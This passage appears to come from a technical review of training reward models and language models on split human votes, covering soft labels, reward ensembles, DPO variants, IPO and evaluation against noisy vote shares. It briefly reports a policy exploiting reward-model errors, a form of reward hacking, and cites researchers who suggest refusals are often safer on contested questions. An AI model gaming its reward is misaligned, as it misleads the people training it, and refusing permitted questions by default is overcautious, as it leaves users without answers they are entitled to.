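| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1%, 0.81 | 64.8%, 0.89 | 65.7%, 0.96 | 71.6%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.73 | 71.5%, 0.63 |
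| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3%, 0.72 | 68.6%, 1.28 | 70.6%, 0.72 | 71.7%, 0.64 | 71.7%, 0.63 | 70.3%, 0.65 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6%, 0.58 | 69.0%, 0.90 | 78.3%, 0.52 | 82.9%, 0.46 | 80.7%, 0.50 | 83.1%, 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1%, 0.42 | 85.1%, 0.44 | 88.2%, 0.39 | 88.0%, 0.41 | 88.8%, 0.39 | 87.6%, 0.42 |

For the Bradley–Terry models, soft labels gave a lower log loss than majority labels in five of the six settings, and the gap was large on MultiPref and PersonalLLM. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in four settings. The small soft-label model trained on MultiPref did worse than chance, perhaps because the dataset's many close votes gave a small model too little to learn from.

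Adding a spread without thresholds had no consistent effect on accuracy. The plain Gaussian model was more accurate than the soft-label Bradley–Terry model in three settings and less accurate in the other three. It also tended to learn strongly correlated means and spreads, and the threshold labels weakened this correlation.

Fang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms the alternatives. On RewardBench accuracy, 11 of the 18 threshold models in their table beat all three baselines, and two tied with the best baseline. The gains are largest on MultiPref and at most about one percentage point on HelpSteer2. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

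The larger problem is that the threshold models were trained with labels from other models, and the baselines weren't. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, DeepSeek Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek Flash 81.7%, so their labels carry information about what makes a good answer. A fairer test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same labels as an additional training task. Copying the labelling models doesn't fully explain the results, though, since the 8B model trained on MultiPref with Flash labels scored higher than Flash itself.

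RewardBench also names one correct answer in each pair, so a model gets a low log loss by being confident in that answer rather than by predicting the vote share accurately. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, the differences in accuracy were small. All six 1B models trained on HelpSteer3 and all six trained on PersonalLLM had a log loss above 0.693 on PPE-P, which is worse than predicting 0.5 every time. The results are decent evidence that threshold labels make a better reward model, but little evidence about whether the spreads measure disagreement.

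### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. In every comparison, each function scores one answer above the other. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. With ten equally weighted functions and p* = 0.7, seven would score A above B. The calibration error is the squared difference between that total weight and the share of people who prefer A, averaged over comparisons.

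An ensemble of reward functions can represent some cycles. If three equally weighted functions rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the weight. The ensemble can't represent a cycle in which each of these wins has a 70% share, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. People with fixed, consistent rankings couldn't produce that cycle either, so some people's preferences would have to be circular or depend on which pair they see.

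The main guarantee is that for any target squared error ε, some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions achieves it. In the proof, k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally. The number who favour A on each comparison is then binomial, so the squared error averages p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must have an error no larger than this average. An ensemble of only 25 functions can therefore keep the mean squared error to 0.01 or less, a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

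The proof doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

A second theorem limits the weight on outliers, functions that disagree with people unusually often, but the limit is weak when people are divided. In HelpSteer2, about 26% of votes go to the less popular answer, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator about that often. One version of the theorem then guarantees only that functions disagreeing with annotators more than 78% of the time get at most half the weight.

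The researchers build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares with squared error. They train each later model so that its logistic output matches the residual, which is the vote share minus the share that the current ensemble gives to A. After adding a model, they readjust all the weights. Suppose the vote share is 0.7 and the first model gives A a share of 1. The residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second model toward B, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then match the vote share.

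When the ensemble already fits a comparison, the published formula gives a residual of 0. A logistic output can approach 0 only by strongly preferring the second answer, so the new model learns a preference where no correction is needed. It would be worth checking how the procedure treats these comparisons before copying it.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models, starting from Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to achieve lower error than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. But they counted a single function as predicting 1 or 0, depending on which answer it scores higher. On a comparison where the labels split seven to three, this gives a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.847 predicts 0.7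 and has no error.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than an ordinary reward model trained on soft targets. The ensemble does add a set of definite preferences that could each belong to someone. Part of its measured error is noise in the votes. With p* = 0.7 and four votes per comparison, even a perfect ensemble would have a squared error of about 0.05.

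The researchers also tested whether the models in an ensemble differ. Each model ranked 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 between the MultiPref models and from 0.22 to 0.50 between the Reddit models. The rankings clearly differ, but weak models could also produce different rankings by making different mistakes.

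Their examples suggest that many differences between the models are modest. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers the models ranked highest were all neutral and varied mainly in emphasis and length. For a question about the hardest sport to play, two of the five models shown ranked the same answer highest, while another model's top answer included chess.

The ensemble's members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose opinion is evenly split on long versus short answers to one prompt and on formal versus casual answers to another. The vote shares would be the same whether the people who like long answers prefer formal answers or casual ones. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated ensemble. They also point out that matching the vote shares for every pair of answers doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices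 among three or more. Best-of-three questions fill the same gap.

### Using these models on a divided comparison

When judges split five to five between two answers and a single-score model scores them equally, reinforcement learning doesn't favour either one. The penalty for moving away from the original language model then tends to preserve that model's balance between them. This may be good enough if both answers are acceptable, but the developer can't tell whether they are.

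With a mean and a spread, the developer can avoid divisive answers. Fang and colleagues try scoring an answer by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. For example, only 10% of impressions fall below r − 1.28s, where r is the mean and s is the spread. By this score, an answer with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 gets −1.56, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5 gets −0.14 and ranks higher. When they used their reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers, lower quantiles led to better selections according to UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model. UltraRM-13b gives each answer a single score, so the result shows that answers with a large spread often scored worse on it, but not that fewer people would dislike the selected answers.

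They also trained a language model against reward models built from MultiPref. When the reward model was the majority-label Bradley–Terry model or the plain Gaussian one, the language model's UltraRM scores soon fell, a sign that it was exploiting the reward model's errors. They report no such decline for reward models that used soft labels or thresholds.

Spreads don't show who is on which side, so a developer who wants to serve both sides needs something like an ensemble. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model on each reward function. The system can then show users the different answers, merge them into one, choose the model that best fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Each additional model adds to the cost. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer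 than reproducing the split.

Random selection reproduces the vote share only if each language model nearly always gives the answer its reward function scores higher. Suppose seven of ten reward functions score A 1 unit above B, the other three score B 1 unit above A, and the original language model is equally likely to give A or B. If the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 1, a language model trained on one of these functions gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it gives either. Choosing among the ten at random then produces A 59% of the time instead of 70%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it produces A almost exactly 70% of the time.

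An ensemble doesn't distinguish indifference from division either. Halpern and colleagues assume that reward functions never produce ties, so half of the functions favour A whether people are indifferent or evenly split. Small margins within each function might indicate indifference, but pairwise calibration depends only on which answer each function scores higher, so it doesn't constrain the margins.

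The most direct solution is to ask each annotator to rate each answer as good, acceptable or bad, as well as choose between them. If all ten annotators rate both answers acceptable, a five-to-five vote reflects indifference. If five rate A good and B bad while the other five do the opposite, opinion is divided. These ratings could also replace the judge models' labels in the threshold method, so that the spreads depend on how much people's opinions of each answer vary.

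## Training a language model directly on soft targets

DPO, which trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model, uses the language model's probabilities as scores. A soft target works in DPO as it does in a reward model, and training stops when the predicted preference equals the vote share. But the model's answers can become much more lopsided than the vote. At a typical setting, training on a seven-to-three vote for A makes a model that was equally likely to give A or B about 4,800 times as likely to give A as B.

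### How DPO turns probabilities into scores

Write π(A) for the probability that the language model gives answer A, and π_ref(A) for the same probability in the starting model. The last stage of RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

average score − β KL(π, π_ref),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the known solution to this problem:

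π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. Solving for the score instead gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and Z cancels in the difference. The margin is therefore

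m = β [ ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) ],

which is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B since training began.

Standard DPO applies log loss to this margin, so a vote for A costs −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. With a soft target f, the loss is

L = −f ln σ(m) − (1 − f) ln σ(−m).

Researchers call this conservative DPO, whether f is a smoothed label or an actual vote share. Noise-corrected DPO uses the same formula with a target that allows for flipped votes. If q = σ(m) is the predicted preference, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is β(q − f). This is a reward model's gradient multiplied by β, so training on ten separate votes again has the same minimum as training on one averaged row.

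### Where training stops

The gradient is zero when m equals ln(f/(1 − f)), a result that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state for preference probabilities in general. Substituting the definition of the margin gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (f/(1 − f))^(1/β).

For a seven-to-three vote and β = 0.1, the last factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. The loss is at its minimum and the predicted preference is exactly 0.7, but a model that was equally likely to give A or B at the start gives B once for about every 4,800 times it gives A. Raising β to 0.5 reduces the factor to about 5.4.

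A model can reach odds of 4,800 to 1 through small changes spread over the tokens of an answer. These odds correspond to a change of 8.5 in the log-odds, so if A has 100 tokens, raising the log-probability of each by 0.085 is enough.

The formula describes a change from the starting model, so A doesn't necessarily become the likelier answer. If the starting model gave B 10,000 times as often as A, the trained model still gives B about twice as often. Wills and colleagues also warn that both answers may lose probability. If both start at 1%, and A falls to 0.1% and B to 0.00002%, the odds of A over B are close to 4,800 to 1, but nearly all of the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

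The result also assumes that the model can set the odds for each comparison freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where it can't. Three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. A model with a single adjustable number, θ, gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising the middle answer's probability relative to the worst one's requires a larger θ, which lowers the best answer's probability. With 50 comparisons between the middle and worst answers and five for each other pair, DPO gives θ = 0.40. The best answer is then the least likely, at 21%, and the average score is 0.895, below the 1.0 that equal probabilities would give. With ten comparisons for each pair, the best answer gets 48%. A real language model is far more flexible, but like a reward model it shares parameters between comparisons, so the number of votes on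 each comparison still matters.

### A separate reward model leads to the same odds

Training a reward model first doesn't change the stopping point. On the same votes, a reward model learns a margin of 0.847. The optimal RLHF policy then multiplies the starting odds by e^(0.847/β), which is the same factor of 4,800 at β = 0.1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds.

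Maximising the score produces the extreme odds, and the penalty only limits how extreme they get. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, even a 51% share for A would make the model always give A. They call the near-disappearance of minority answers preference collapse, and note that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They argue that stopping training early can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased.

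Whether this is a problem depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer would want the model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues instead consider questions such as whether a restaurant chain should add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The split between customers is useful information in this case, and it is lost if the model always names the majority's choice.

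In practice, DPO and RLHF can differ when votes are unanimous, which often happens when there are only a few. The best margin is then infinite, and the optimal model never gives B, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because reward models tend to underfit such data, which keeps their scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Adding one imaginary vote to each side turns a three-to-nothing vote into a target of 0.8. That makes the optimum finite, but at β = 0.1 it still multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million.

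### IPO puts a limit on the change

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) so that the penalty keeps its force when votes are unanimous. They start with an objective that covers both methods:

E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π, π_ref).

The answer y comes from the model being trained, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the comparison answers. The term p*(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and τ is the weight of the penalty. If Ψ converts this probability into log-odds, the optimum is the same as for DPO and RLHF. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a unanimous preference can outweigh any penalty. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

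The change in log-odds since the start of training is

h_π(A, B) = ln[ π(A) π_ref(B) / (π(B) π_ref(A)) ],

and at the IPO optimum it equals

[ p*(A ≻ μ) − p*(B ≻ μ) ] / τ,

where p*(A ≻ μ) is the average chance that A beats an answer drawn from μ. Suppose μ gives only A and B, equally often, and an answer ties with a copy of itself. With p* = 0.7, A's average is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4. At τ = 0.1 the log-odds change by 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the odds change by a factor of 7.4. In general, for two answers, the change in log-odds is (2f − 1)/(2τ).

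Nobody has to calculate those averages to train the model. The loss for a single vote, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it, is the square of

h_π(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1, each vote for A sets a target of +5 for h_π(A, B), and each vote for B sets a target of −5. Squared error is lowest at the average target, which is 2 when A gets seven votes and B gets three. IPO can therefore use either raw votes or vote shares.

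| Vote share for A | Vote odds | DPO, change in odds at β = 0.1 | IPO, change in odds at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 148 |

The last two columns understate how much IPO can change the odds, because β and τ are on different scales. For nearly even votes, DPO changes the log-odds by about 4(f − 0.5)/β and IPO by (f − 0.5)/τ, so a τ of 0.025 corresponds to a β of 0.1. At that setting, IPO changes the odds by a factor of about 3,000 for a seven-to-three vote. Adjusting τ does not remove the difference in the bottom row, where IPO's change is always finite.

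That limit can also leave the less popular answer more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's fixed margin has to be large enough to overcome the starting model's bias. At τ = 0.1, if the starting model favours B by more than 148 to 1, B remains more likely even after a unanimous vote for A. If the vote is seven to three for A, B remains more likely at any bias above 7.4 to 1.

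With more than two answers, the optimum depends on which answers people compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how the preferences, the sampling distribution μ and the starting model determine it. Suppose A gets 70% of the votes against B and 70% against a third answer, C, while B gets 95% against C. If μ samples all three equally often, IPO at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.6. With the same votes, if 80% of the sampled answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, IPO divides those odds by 5.

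### Geometric DPO gives close votes less weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the vote share in another way. In the DPO formula, it replaces π(A) with the weighted geometric average π(A)^f π(B)^(1−f), replaces π(B) with π(A)^(1−f) π(B)^f, and does the same for the starting model. The exponents combine, and the loss becomes

L = −ln σ( (2f − 1) m ).

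When the votes split evenly, 2f − 1 is zero and the comparison has no effect on training. A seven-to-three vote multiplies the margin by 0.4, and a unanimous vote leaves it unchanged.

At a margin of 0, the gradient for a seven-to-three vote is −0.20 under both geometric and conservative DPO. At a margin of 0.847, conservative DPO has reached its target and its gradient is zero, while geometric DPO still has a gradient of −0.17. At a margin of 5, conservative DPO has a gradient of +0.29, which lowers the margin, while geometric DPO has a gradient of −0.05, which still raises it. Under geometric DPO, a larger margin lowers the loss for any vote share above one half, so the vote share acts as a weight on the majority label and is never matched as a target.

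Geometric DPO pushes the margin up without limit only if the developer first averages the votes into one row. If ten votes, seven of them for the same response, are kept as separate rows, each label is 0 or 1, so geometric DPO becomes ordinary DPO and training stops at a prediction of 0.7. The two formats don't share a minimum because the loss isn't linear in the label.

The researchers justify the method by arguing that conservative DPO makes unnecessary updates when votes are close, because it forces the probabilities of two equally good answers into balance. More exactly, an even split pulls the odds between the two answers back to those of the starting model, so it has no effect at the start of training and later only resists changes that come from other comparisons. A developer may want that resistance if ten annotators really are split five to five, but it serves little purpose if all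 ten are indifferent.

In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that DPO learns equal scores for two answers when preferences are close to even, and so fails to tell them apart. Equal scores are correct if people are evenly split. Their criticism is stronger when each comparison has a single recorded winner. They found that both answers were rated equally in about 17% of comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings. A hard label on such a tie trains the model toward a preference that isn't in the ratings.

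The same geometric average can be used in IPO, where it multiplies the squared loss by (2f − 1)² and leaves the target at 1/(2τ), so every share above one half has the same target as a unanimous vote. IPO's formula is best taken from the original paper, because the geometric DPO paper writes it with a margin that already includes β. Read literally, that version would set the target for the log-odds at 50 instead of 5 when β is 0.1.

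### Better predictions, fewer wins

The 2024 experiments with geometric DPO are still relevant, though the models they used are long out of date. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. To get each soft label, they took PaLM 2-L's probabilities for the two verdicts and averaged them over both orders of the answers. For standard DPO, they rounded the same probabilities to hard labels.

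Most soft labels in the usual preference datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built comparisons in which the answers were closer in quality. One set used Plasma Plan, a dataset of human-written, step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. They paired about 60,000 of these plans with plans by PaLM 2-L. A "skewed" version left out pairs with labels of 0.8 or above. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each trained model beat PaLM 2-L, with PaLM 2-L as the judge.

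| Dataset | Starting model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Geometric DPO ranked first on every dataset, though on Plasma Plan it led DPO by just 20 of the 861 test prompts. Conservative DPO fell well behind on datasets with many moderate labels, but it was the best on average at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would choose. DPO's accuracy at these predictions dropped from 94.0% on comparisons like those in training to 61.6% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans and 66.3% when GPT-3.5 had.

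The researchers attribute the gap to a mismatch between objectives. Conservative DPO fits the distribution of preferences, but their models generate text greedily, always taking the most likely next token. An accurate fit doesn't help if the most likely answer is poor. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers whose scores rise steadily from first to last. The training data have two peaks, one among the low-scoring answers. The model they derive from conservative DPO keeps its highest peak among those low-scoring answers, while the models from DPO and geometric DPO move probability to the high-scoring end.

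The simulation effectively uses a penalty weight of β = 1, where a seven-to-three vote changes the odds only by a factor of 7/3. That often isn't enough to change which answer is likeliest, while the factor of 4,800 at β = 0.1 usually is. A simpler explanation for the gap in the language model experiments is that conservative DPO stops sooner and stays closer to a starting model that won only 48% of the time. A smaller β might have closed the gap. The paper's plot of win rates at several values of β, where DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3, leaves out conservative DPO.

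The choice of judge also favours methods that push past the target. PaLM 2-L labelled the training data, wrote the answers that the trained models had to beat, and judged the results. If it gives one style of plan a probability of 0.7, a model that always writes in that style will win more often than one that sometimes doesn't. The win rate also counts a verdict of 0.51 as a full win. When the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities instead, DPO scored 63.9% on Plasma Plan, conservative DPO 60.3% and geometric DPO 64.8%, so conservative DPO trailed DPO by 3.6 points rather than 7.2. The experiment is fair evidence that pushing past the target improves results when the model that set the target is also the judge, but it can't show whether a divided group of people would like the results better.

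### Guarding against errors in the soft target

A soft target may itself be wrong. DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, trains against the worst plausible error in it. For a soft target f, the method considers every target within

√( ρ f(1 − f) )

of f, where the developer chooses ρ. If the model currently predicts that A wins, DPO-PRO uses the lowest target in this range, and if it predicts that B wins, the highest. The calculation takes one line of code.

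With ten votes, ρ = 0.1 makes the allowance exactly one standard error. For a seven-to-three vote, the allowance is 0.145, so the targets run from 0.555 to 0.845. Training stops when the prediction reaches 0.555, the end of the range nearest to an even split. At β = 0.1, this changes the odds by a factor of 9, compared with 4,800 for a target of 0.7. If the range includes 0.5, as it does for a six-to-four vote, a target on the other side of 0.5 counts against any change from the starting odds, so the best model keeps them. At ρ = 0.1, this applies to every share between 0.35 and 0.65.

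Kim and colleagues describe this as a penalty on confident predictions about uncertain preferences. But the allowance is zero when f is 0 or 1, so a three-to-nothing vote gets no protection unless the developer smooths the share first. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a longer account of the method, confirms that binary labels reduce it to standard DPO.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with soft targets from a reward model, which they adjusted to simulate flip rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini rated the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred one. DrDPO is an earlier robust method that guards against shifts in the prompts and answers as well as in the preferences.

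| Method | No noise | Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO does worse than both alternatives until the noise reaches 0.6. At that level, the noise reverses the targets. A true preference of 0.9 becomes a target of 0.42, and every target lies between 0.4 and 0.6, on the opposite side of one half from the true preference. With ρ = 0.1, the best response to all of these targets is to keep the starting odds. DPO-PRO's advantage in the last column probably comes from learning less from the reversed targets. The average reward scores are consistent with this explanation. They were almost identical for the two larger values of ρ (499.6 and 499.4) and lower for ρ = 0.008 (446.7)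 and DPO (400.4).

The results were better in the maternal health programme, where human-written reward functions could serve as a standard. Every version of DPO-PRO scored higher than DPO on these functions. Without added noise, the scores were 5,531 to 5,797 for DPO-PRO and 5,465 for DPO. Win rates were mixed, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, which had also supplied the soft targets.

None of these experiments uses human vote shares. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does not use them either. It trains with the soft-target loss but takes its soft targets from a base model's probabilities. When an evaluator has labelled a comparison, it sets the target to 1 for the preferred answer. It is still an open question how conservative DPO, geometric DPO and DPO-PRO would compare on real seven-to-three votes.

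### Making answers follow the vote

A developer may want the model to give A 70% of the time because 70% of people prefer it. If users split the same way as the annotators, always giving A suits 70% of them, while drawing answers in proportion to the votes suits only 58% on average, because the draw matches a user's preference with probability 0.7² + 0.3². Proportional answers make more sense when the purpose is to represent a range of opinion, for example in a simulated survey or when someone asks for many suggestions. Xiao and colleagues likewise want answers to match preferences only where there is no single correct answer.

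Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety:

average of [ r(y) − ln π(y) ].

The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy of the model's answers. For two answers, setting the derivative to zero gives

ln( π(A)/π(B) ) = r(A) − r(B).

A reward model that fits a seven-to-three vote scores A 0.847 higher than B, so the language model gives A and B at odds of 7 to 3, regardless of the starting model and β. Xiao and colleagues prove that −ln π is the only regulariser that reproduces the vote in this way, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would reproduce it only if the starting model gave every answer equal probability. If the starting model gave B four times as often as A, the trained model would give A 37% of the time.

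The first attempt to use the formula on real text failed. When only two answers are possible, they share all the probability, but a language model can also produce an astronomical number of meaningless strings, and each gets a little probability. If a million of them score 10 points below B, together they are still 45 times as likely as B. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and lower usually means more natural. The output of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the KL penalty. With Llama 2 7B the figures were much closer, at 7.15 and 5.48.

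Xiao and colleagues address this by penalising meaningless answers by ln(1/ε), where ε is a small number. With ε at one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 points, and the million strings together become far less likely than B. Among meaningful answers, the probabilities still follow the scores. In their experiments, this version reduced the KL divergence between the language model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The match is still far from exact, and because the target is the reward model's distribution, any error in its scores carries over to the answers.

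*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar result without a reward model. It applies log loss to the model's own odds and leaves the starting model out of the comparison:

−(1/α) ln[ π(winner)^α / (π(winner)^α + π(loser)^α) ].

On a seven-to-three vote, this loss is lowest when the model's odds for the majority answer over the other are (7/3)^(1/α). These odds are 7 to 3 at α = 1 and about 4,800 to 1 at α = 0.1, so α sets how closely the model follows the vote. A KL penalty on the model's output as a whole keeps it from producing nonsense on text that nobody compared. The penalty also applies to A and B, so it pulls their odds somewhat toward the starting model's, and even at α = 1 they match the vote only approximately.

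## How well soft targets work and how many votes they need

A model trained on soft targets should predict how new annotators would split on a comparison. Tests of this should use votes on comparisons that weren't in the training data, because a model can memorise its training examples. The votes should preferably also come from new annotators, so that a good score doesn't just reflect the habits of a few people.

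### Three ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is log loss on the held-out votes, and one vote per comparison is enough. At p* = 0.7, a perfect model averages 0.611 per vote, and anything above that is KL divergence. A developer can compare two models on the same votes without knowing this minimum, because it cancels in the difference.

A developer can also check calibration against vote shares when each comparison has only one vote. The developer groups comparisons by the model's prediction and checks, for example, whether A gets about 70% of the votes in the group where the model predicts about 0.7. As with AI judges, a model can pass this test by always predicting the overall average.

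The developer can catch that failure by checking whether the model is less certain where people disagree more. The usual measure is the correlation, across comparisons, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the vote share. This requires several votes on each comparison.

Suppose that in half of the comparisons 90% of people prefer A, in the other half 60% do, and every comparison has enough votes that A always has the majority. The table shows three models' scores on this mixture.

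| | Correct model | Constant model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for A | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Accuracy against majority labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Calibration error against majority labels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error against vote shares | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Log loss on new votes | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| Less certain where people disagree | yes | no | no |

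Calibration error and log loss favor overconfident models when they are measured against majority labels. If 60% of people prefer A, the right prediction is 0.6, but the majority label is always A, so a correct model appears underconfident by 0.4. Its log loss is 0.51, while a model that predicts 0.99 gets 0.01. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models because both favor A.

Even work on preference strength often tests models against majority labels. For MultiPref, *ResponseRank* evaluates against the majority label and ignores ties. Accuracy on those labels doesn't measure whether a model can predict that a vote would be close.

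### The noise floor

Squared error against vote shares avoids this problem, but it is never zero, because the vote share itself is a noisy estimate. If f is the share among n independent votes and q is the prediction, the expected squared error is

E[(f − q)²] = (p* − q)² + p*(1 − p*)/n.

The last term is the noise floor, the error that remains when the prediction is exactly right. With p* = 0.7 and five votes, it is 0.21/5, or 0.042. A model that predicts 0.5 would score 0.082, about half of which comes from noise in the votes. KL divergence from the vote share to the prediction also has a noise floor.

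| Votes per comparison | Squared error of a perfect model | KL divergence of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A developer can estimate the squared-error floor without knowing p*, because f(1 − f)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it for any comparison with at least two votes. A four-to-one vote, for example, gives 0.16/4, or 0.04. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the model's average squared error gives an unbiased estimate of the model's squared error against p*. With five votes, dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes the estimate of the floor a fifth too low on average. KL divergence has no such exact correction, because entropy isn't a polynomial in p*.

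### Soft labels against label smoothing

If soft targets help only by making a model less confident, label smoothing could give the same benefit without the cost of extra votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Annotators decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

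Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others. The training targets were the majority label, the full distribution of 100 votes, or the majority label smoothed at one of five strengths. The smoothing formula here spreads the removed probability over all three labels, so a strength of 0.5 leaves 0.67 on the majority label. The figures are averages over five runs.

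| Training labels | KL divergence from votes | Uncertainty correlation | Accuracy | Calibration error against majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.226 | 0.487 | 76.9% | 0.036 |
| Smoothed, 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.489 | 76.5% | 0.047 |
| Smoothed, 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.487 | 76.2% | 0.049 |
| Smoothed, 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 | 76.4% | 0.077 |
| Smoothed, 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.460 | 77.4% | 0.099 |
| Smoothed, 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 77.5% | 0.201 |
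| Vote distribution | 0.136 | 0.643 | 77.8% | 0.098 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without extra votes, but it didn't improve the uncertainty correlation at any strength. It softens every label by the same amount, so it can't show which sentence pairs people disagree on. The last column measures calibration against majority labels, which distorts the result. Training on the vote distribution made calibration look nearly three times worse, even though the model's probabilities were much closer to the votes.

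Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much annotators disagreed. On the third with the most disagreement, smoothing at 0.5 had a lower KL divergence than soft labels, 0.143 compared with 0.167. Soft labels did better on the third with the least disagreement, with 0.121 compared with 0.265 for smoothing.

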